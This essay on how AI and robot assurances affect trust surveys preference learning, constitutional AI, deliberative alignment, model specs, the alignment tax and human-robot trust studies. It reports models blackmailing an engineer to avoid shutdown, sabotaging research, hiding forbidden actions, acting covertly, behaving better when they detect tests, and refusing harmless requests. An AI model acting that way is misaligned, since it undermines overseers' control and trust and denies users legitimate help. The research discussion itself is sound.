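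Suppose an office assistant has found an embarrassing email about the engineer who is about to shut it down. Before training, it writes a threat 20 per cent of the time and a harmless reply otherwise. The reward model scores the harmless reply 2 points higher. The best policy still writes the threat 3.3 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 0.5 per cent with β = 0.5, and no positive β brings the figure to zero. This training only makes the threat rarer, whereas a shield would remove it from the options.

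The scores also reflect only what the raters noticed, so a misleading answer can still score highly. Anyone who wants to know what the model has learned to value would have to infer it from thousands of separate choices.

### Putting the principles in words

Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in preference learning.

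Training a model on written principles works only if the model already has some grasp of the words in them. Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved* makes this point about "helpful" and "harmless", and attributes models' understanding of these words to their early training on human text.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers presented in 2024, teaches a model to reason about a specification before it answers. The developers put the relevant rules in a model's prompts and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model, the judge, uses the rules to help select good examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the judge rates as compliant. The judge does not see the reasoning at this stage, so the reward does not depend directly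 on what the reasoning says.

| Method | What goes in | What training optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Pairs of responses and people's choices between them | Scores from a reward model fitted to those choices | A model that tends to write what raters prefer |
| Constitutional AI | Written principles, with the model's own drafts, criticisms and comparisons | Likeness to the rewritten drafts, then scores based on the principles | A model that tends to follow the principles without having them in view |
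| Deliberative alignment | A specification and examples of reasoning that applies it | Likeness to the examples, then the judge's score | A model that recalls relevant rules and reasons about them before it answers |

All three are integral assurances, because undoing the training would change what the model does. But the principles are no longer a separate component that an engineer could inspect or switch off.

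### Examples with reasons

A model can copy the good behaviour in its training examples without learning which other situations call for it. Anthropic saw this in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him.

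In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude.

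They then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average over the three tests.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that explain the ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
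| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

Every example in the first added set showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the tests, but the effect was small. For the next set, the researchers had the model write the examples under an instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and then removed the instruction before training. In the resulting responses, the model more often reasoned about why the tempting action was wrong instead of passing over it.

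In the advice set, a user asks the model for help with an ethical problem. The model faces no temptation itself and uses no tools. It drafts a reply, then rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and revises the reply to fit. Training without this revision step had almost no effect.

The model's explanations changed too. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was a grey area but that their goal required it. In one response after the advice training, the model listed blackmail as the first of five options, rejected it as coercion and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

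Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still did this.

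### Whether good conduct carries over

Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests reduced measured misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, and so did training on advice that did not resemble them. But training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of those audits.

Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Training on a test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Penalising a model's written reasoning similarly makes that reasoning less useful as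 evidence.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about such training as a whole. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

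The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that generalised badly and others that generalised better, mostly in small and medium-sized models from 2025. They acknowledge that their tests may miss other harmful behaviour, that they have no systematic evidence about larger models, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. Lindsey wrote almost seven months later about models that do more on their own. Anyone giving a model an unfamiliar kind of task should probably assume that Lindsey is right until someone has tested the model on it.

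### Which value gives way

Training on principles also requires deciding what happens when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. OpenAI and Microsoft have published more explicit rankings.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version of its rules, explains that models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The values are not strictly ranked, but levels of authority are. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this order: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

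In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains when each kind of rule can be overridden. Instructions at the highest level, called "root", can come only from the Spec itself. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so, and context alone can override a guideline. Suppose someone tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but should order the cake if the user acknowledges the earlier instruction and still wants it. Mowshowitz would let people make such instructions harder for themselves to override.

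In the off-switch game, an agent bypasses its user once it is sure enough of what the user wants. In the Spec, OpenAI objects that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should instead raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the choice to them. It may still use what it knows about them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers can take into account that the user once asked for predictable hours, provided it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

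Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers and models learn little from them about difficult cases. If the quality of the reasoning in examples matters as much as Kutasov and colleagues found, this is a serious weakness in a document meant to guide training. Mowshowitz also regrets that the requirement to control side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can waive it.

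Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts more weight on prohibitions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the Code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), then the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override its Absolute Constraints, which cover matters such as help with weapons, or its Human Control Requirements. Under the Human Control Requirements, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and must not set its own goals, extend its access or keep working after its authorisation expires.

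Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that, under Microsoft's draft rulebook, a model must fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule. Suppose a language model plans the escort mission, and its operator has forbidden it to open the gates of a closed military road. The supervisor wants the convoy out by noon, and only that road is fast enough. Under the draft, the model should report that it can't meet the deadline, even if it has found the code for the gates.

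In planning terms, Microsoft's absolute rules are constraints, and its ranking of Code, operator and user is a strict priority order. Below these, the decision process is closer to a weighted sum. Models should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the loss from refusing a legitimate request, and consider how reversible the harm would be and how directly the request would contribute to it.

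A planner with a cap on risk rejects every route that it estimates to be above the cap. Training a model on a rule marked "absolute" gives no such certainty, because the training still works by changing probabilities. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft acknowledges that writing objectives down does not guarantee an aligned model, and that a model may depart from the Code when a situation is unfamiliar or unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

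When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any model on it. The company plans to revise the document and use it to guide development from 2027. The draft may have made some readers trust Microsoft's models more, but deleting it would not have changed how those models behaved, so it was at most a supplemental assurance.

### What the training costs

Researchers call any loss of ability from such training the alignment tax. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the preference learning used to make InstructGPT lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text back into the training reduced the losses but did not remove all of them. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

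Those figures are old, and current ones are harder to find. Measuring the tax properly requires comparing two versions of a model that differ only in this training, and developers of leading models rarely publish such comparisons. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* cover misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, so they don't show whether the advice training made Claude worse at mathematics or programming. A large loss seems unlikely, because the training used only 3 million tokens of examples. OpenAI's monitorability tax is a more recent measurement, but it measures what is given up to keep reasoning readable, not to make a model obey rules. Microsoft has said that it will accept some loss of capability, generality or autonomy to keep its models under control, but it has not said how much.

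Refusals of harmless requests are easier to count. XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright.

A small increase in mistaken refusals can affect more people than the harm that a stricter model prevents. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a stricter model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests instead of 70 per cent, but also 3 per cent of harmless ones instead of 1 per cent. In 100,000 requests, it refuses 20 more harmful ones and 1,998 more harmless ones. The stricter model is better if the harmful requests are for help with a bioweapon, but not if they are for rude jokes. Better reasoning can improve both rates at once. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained with deliberative alignment, resisted more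 attempts to trick it into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor GPT-4o.

Developers sometimes intend a model to lose an ability. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If assurance cost is measured as lost reward, it is 10 points here. But if the company wanted to make the model less useful to attackers, the lower score is the intended result. It is still a loss for a security team that uses the model to test its own network.

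Removing data also works differently from teaching a principle. A model that refuses to write an attack may still have the ability to, and someone who can retrain it may be able to undo the refusal. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder. But a model that still scores 80 per cent after the removal has evidently acquired most of the skill some other way, so the removal has not made it harmless.

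### An assurance that shows only in conduct

The supervisor of the escort vehicle can watch it brake early for a barrier on every trip. A user of a language model has far fewer chances to see it act on its principles, because most tasks offer no temptation to violate them. Suppose one task in 1,000 does. A model that gives in to temptation 22 per cent of the time would still have about an 80 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without misbehaving, compared with 99 per cent for a model that gives in 1 per cent of the time. A user who sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 tasks therefore still has little idea which of the two models they have.

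Developers can deliberately tempt a model to misbehave. If it resists 300 temptations in a row, its rate of misbehaviour on temptations of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. Microsoft is building tests of this sort for its Code. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a first set covering 15 behaviours. One scenario checks whether a model stops a file transfer when told to, without also undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. One of Microsoft's own models generated the test conversations, so they may share that model's blind spots.

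A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to train models not to act covertly, for instance by withholding information from users. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Under OpenAI's Spec, models should now treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This rule would help if models followed it, but their awareness of being tested could also distort a test of whether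 they do.

Reading a model's reasoning can help developers find out why it behaved well, but this may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such a monitor might one day distinguish a model that rejects blackmail on principle from one that has recognised that it is being tested, but an ordinary user would have to take the developer's word for the result.

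## Whether people rely on the changed agent appropriately

Training a language model on written principles may make it safer without changing how much people rely on it, because the difference rarely shows in ordinary tasks. Israelsen and Ahmed, however, claim that integral assurances, which change how an agent decides, affect trust and reliance more dependably than displays or explanations do.

### What would count as a test

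The simplest test is to give one group of people an agent with the built-in change and another group the same agent without it. Counting how often each group steps in is not enough, because the change also affects how often they should. Suppose the old escort vehicle heads into trouble on 30 missions out of 100, and a more cautious version does so on 10. Supervisors stop the old vehicle 30 times and the new one 20 times, and catch every bad mission in both cases. They rely on the new vehicle more, but their reliance has grown less than its ability, so they now stop 10 missions that would have gone well.

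A good test therefore measures over-reliance as the share of bad actions that people let through, and under-reliance as the share of good actions that they stop. To compare integral with supplemental assurances, researchers would need four groups: one with the built-in change, one with a display, one with both and one with neither. Each available study covers only part of this design.

### Measuring trust and reliance

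Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Heron and Lau (2026) used two in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*. In one, people made judgements, such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. In the other, they answered questions about their experience, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. Other researchers record how often people intervene or take over, how long they leave the agent in autonomous mode, which tasks they delegate, and whether they follow its advice. Israelsen and Ahmed consider behaviour the more objective measure, because people rate their trust inconsistently and may act alike while feeling different levels of trust.

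The measures can also diverge because of timing. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found that a questionnaire at the end of a run did not show the trust people had lost after an early failure. Participants' trust was also slow to change, so a rating taken just after a failure may not reflect its full effect.

Israelsen and Ahmed's example of performance feedback that raised people's stated trust, but was not matched by their behaviour, comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid.

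The paper's abstract emphasises a different result. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Learning why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. Both results can be true, since performance feedback and a reason for errors are different kinds of information. But the abstract's result counts against the claim that supplemental assurances are weak, because an explanation changed what people did, sometimes for the worse, without changing the aid's decisions.

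### When a robot becomes less reliable

Users experience an integral assurance mainly through the agent's behaviour, so it matters how closely their trust follows that behaviour. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot steer itself or share the steering with it. On some runs, the robot's own steering temporarily became unreliable.

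These drops affected how much people trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched modes. But in a statistical analysis, people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. If the same is true of the escort vehicle's supervisors, making the vehicle drive better may change their trust less than its designers hope.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed the runs in which reliability dropped. The robot's operators heard a warning after every wrong turn, with a running total of errors and penalties. Only 39 of their 400 mode switches were responses to a warning. Among operators who did respond, those who had let more warnings go by reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full autonomy (0.42).

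These people may not have trusted the robot more, even though they spent more time in autonomy. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. Alternatively, more time in autonomy may have given the robot more chances to make wrong turns and set off warnings.

The 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how people divided the steering between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. It was a supplemental assurance, so here too, information about an agent changed reliance without improving the agent.

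### Following a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found that a robot's behaviour changed participants' opinion of it but apparently not their cooperation. Each of the 40 participants arrived at a house for lunch with a supposed friend, who was out, and met the friend's robot instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

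The robot then made four odd requests. It asked people to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and it gave them the friend's password. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result. Only 27 of the 40 poured the juice.

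This may not be over-reliance, because the robot's faults had little to do with its requests. A robot that steers badly may still pass on its owner's wishes correctly. With 40 people in two groups, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference in compliance.

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted participants' explanations for their actions. Twenty-six of the 40 said they were just following instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher. Compliance in a laboratory therefore partly reflects obedience to the researchers.

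### The same robot with and without a built-in change

In table-clearing experiments, Chen and colleagues compared one robot with and without an integral change, and people intervened less when the planner took account of their trust. But fewer interventions alone do not show that reliance is better calibrated, and Chen and colleagues stress that maximising trust does not always give the best performance.

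*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* comes closer to the test described above. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole if they thought it was going wrong. The researchers had planned the outcome of every trial, so they could count both missed and unnecessary corrections. They varied how often the robot would succeed if left alone, and whether its movements were legible, predictable or misleading.

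Legible motion did not detectably improve people's judgement of when to step in. One likely reason is that they waited until the robot had covered most of its path, on average 84 to 96 per cent, before correcting it, whether its motion was legible or predictable. By then, even a straight path makes the target fairly obvious. Legibility might matter more for the escort vehicle, because a supervisor who waits until it has nearly reached the valley may be too late.

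The experiment had 20 people for each kind of motion, which was also too few to rule out a useful effect. The rate of missed corrections varied so much between people that a study would need about 70 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

The results for competence were more surprising:

| | Robot succeeds on 25% of trials if left alone | Robot succeeds on 75% |
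|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The researchers had expected the opposite: that people would trust the better robot and miss its mistakes, and interfere needlessly with the worse one. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

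However, the figures in the table are inconsistent. The worse robot should have had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes per person. If people missed 11.3 per cent of the failures, they left about five failures and about 16 successes uncorrected. Failures should then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, not 4.1 per cent. Even if a few people had made nearly all the errors, the average share could not be below 8 per cent.

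Swapping the labels of the two robots in the first two rows would give about 4 per cent for one group and 9 per cent for the other, much closer to the reported 4.1 and 7.1. If someone mixed up the labels, the study supports the original prediction, and good performance made people less watchful. The raw data should be checked before anyone designs a robot around either conclusion.

### A robot that offers help

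Heron and Lau's pilot study shows that a built-in change can raise trust without clearly improving results. People solved two puzzles with a small talking robot. In one, they had to identify a suspect among 24 by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the other, they searched computer logs for a missing robot, and the robot helping them did not have the answer.

A neutral version of the robot mostly answered direct questions. A responsive version also offered help when someone seemed stuck or frustrated. This change is integral because it alters when the robot acts and what it contributes.

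| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the experience, out of 100 | 39 | 67 |
| Trust based on judged reliability, out of 100 | 59 | 77 |
| Puzzle accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Exchanges in which the robot gave helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Exchanges in which it gave encouragement | 0% | 36% |

Both trust scores differed significantly, but accuracy did not. The extra trust may have been partly justified, because the responsive robot gave more useful guidance. But it also said things like "You're asking great questions!", which could make people trust it more even if its guidance was poor. Heron and Lau acknowledge that they tested several changes at once. A better test would check whether people relied on the robot less in the second puzzle, where it knew less.

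The table leaves out five of the 29 participants because the robot failed to understand most of what they said. When Heron and Lau included them, the estimated effect on each trust score fell by about half, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero. They also warn that leaving these people out may have exaggerated the effect, since the robot's manner could have influenced how well the conversations went. Assignment to groups was only partly random, because some people missed their sessions and replacements took the next free slots.

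### Features that nobody designed as assurances

Users also judge an agent by features that its designers never meant as evidence, which Israelsen and Ahmed call implicit assurances. Their examples include worn tyres and a large tool on the front of a robot that makes it look unsafe. They warn that such features can be easier to notice than the intended assurance.

Labels can have the same effect. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided people during a simulated emergency, and all 26 participants followed it, including those it had earlier led along a needlessly roundabout path. When asked why, several mentioned its lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" but gave no information about how well the robot could find an exit.

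The timing of an agent's actions may also affect how much people rely on it. Israelsen and Ahmed describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people decided how many coins to risk with another player. The other player was always a program, but people sometimes believed it was human, and in those cases it had quirks such as irregular pauses between turns. People risked more when they knew they were playing a program. Its consistency may have made it seem more dependable, but people's beliefs about who they were playing could also explain the difference.

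Users are especially likely to misread integral assurances in this way, because they have to interpret changes in the agent's behaviour. When the escort vehicle waits at a junction for another sensor report, the supervisor may think its software has frozen. A wide swing that a planner chose for legibility can look like a steering fault, and a detour around an ambush can look like a wrong turn.

An assurance can lose its benefit if the supervisor misreads the agent's new behaviour. Suppose the old vehicle has a 2 per cent risk of capture and the supervisor leaves it alone. A cautious new version has a 1 per cent risk, but its pauses lead the supervisor to take over on a third of missions, and the risk under remote control is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then 2.3 per cent, which is higher than with the old vehicle. The new vehicle is safer only if the supervisor takes over on fewer than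 a quarter of missions. A short message such as "waiting for a sensor report" might prevent many of these take-overs, so an integral assurance may need a supplemental one to work.

### Trust that extends too far

The opposite danger is that an agent behaves so well in familiar cases that people trust it in cases its assurance doesn't cover. Suppose 95 per cent of the escort vehicle's missions are on dry roads, where its risk model is accurate and it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. On flooded roads, which the model leaves out, it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Its overall success rate is 97 per cent, and a supervisor who relies on that figure will approve a mission through floodwater with far too much confidence.

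A shield or a safety filter could make this worse. It improves the vehicle's record on dry roads, so the supervisor has less reason to keep watching, but the vehicle's driving there doesn't show where the model stops being accurate. A self-assessment that compares the current road with those in the training data could show that. In this respect, the supplemental assurance may do more for calibration than the integral one.

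People don't always notice such limits themselves. One of Salem and colleagues' participants expected a robot "to always give me the right answer and the right thing". The researchers compare this to drivers following satellite navigation into dangerous places. They also ask what would happen if a household robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake.

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a robot that can do what people expect and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They argue that experience with a robot can help people match their expectations to its abilities. That experience has to include the conditions the robot handles badly, because the supervisor could watch fifty dry missions without learning how the robot performs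 in a flood.

People can learn quickly once they see a failure. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, varied how well a robot guided people in a navigation task and found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. But on an escort mission, the first failure may let the pursuer capture the passenger. People may then also lose trust in the vehicle on dry roads, where it is still trustworthy.

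### Why better tests are difficult

Salem and colleagues explain why laboratory studies rarely capture this kind of over-reliance. Trust matters most when people have something to lose, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that puts them in real danger. Even if one did approve it, participants might feel safe because a university was in charge. The robot is also new to them, and some of Salem's participants said they were so absorbed by the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked.

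Sessions are also short. Heron and Lau's lasted about 30 minutes, too short for a user to become complacent or for a rare failure to occur naturally. Researchers can make failures more common, as Desai's team did, but people may then stay more alert than they would with a robot that fails once a year.

Simulated missions could avoid some of these problems. Supervisors could oversee the escort vehicle for several weeks, with their pay depending on the passenger's survival. Some missions could include floods, which the vehicle's risk model does not cover. Researchers could give some supervisors a vehicle with the cautious planner, some a confidence display, some both, and some neither, then count missed and needless take-overs separately for dry and flooded roads. A result on dry roads alone would not settle Israelsen and Ahmed's claim, because an assurance that reduces needless take-overs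 there could also lead supervisors to miss necessary ones in a flood.
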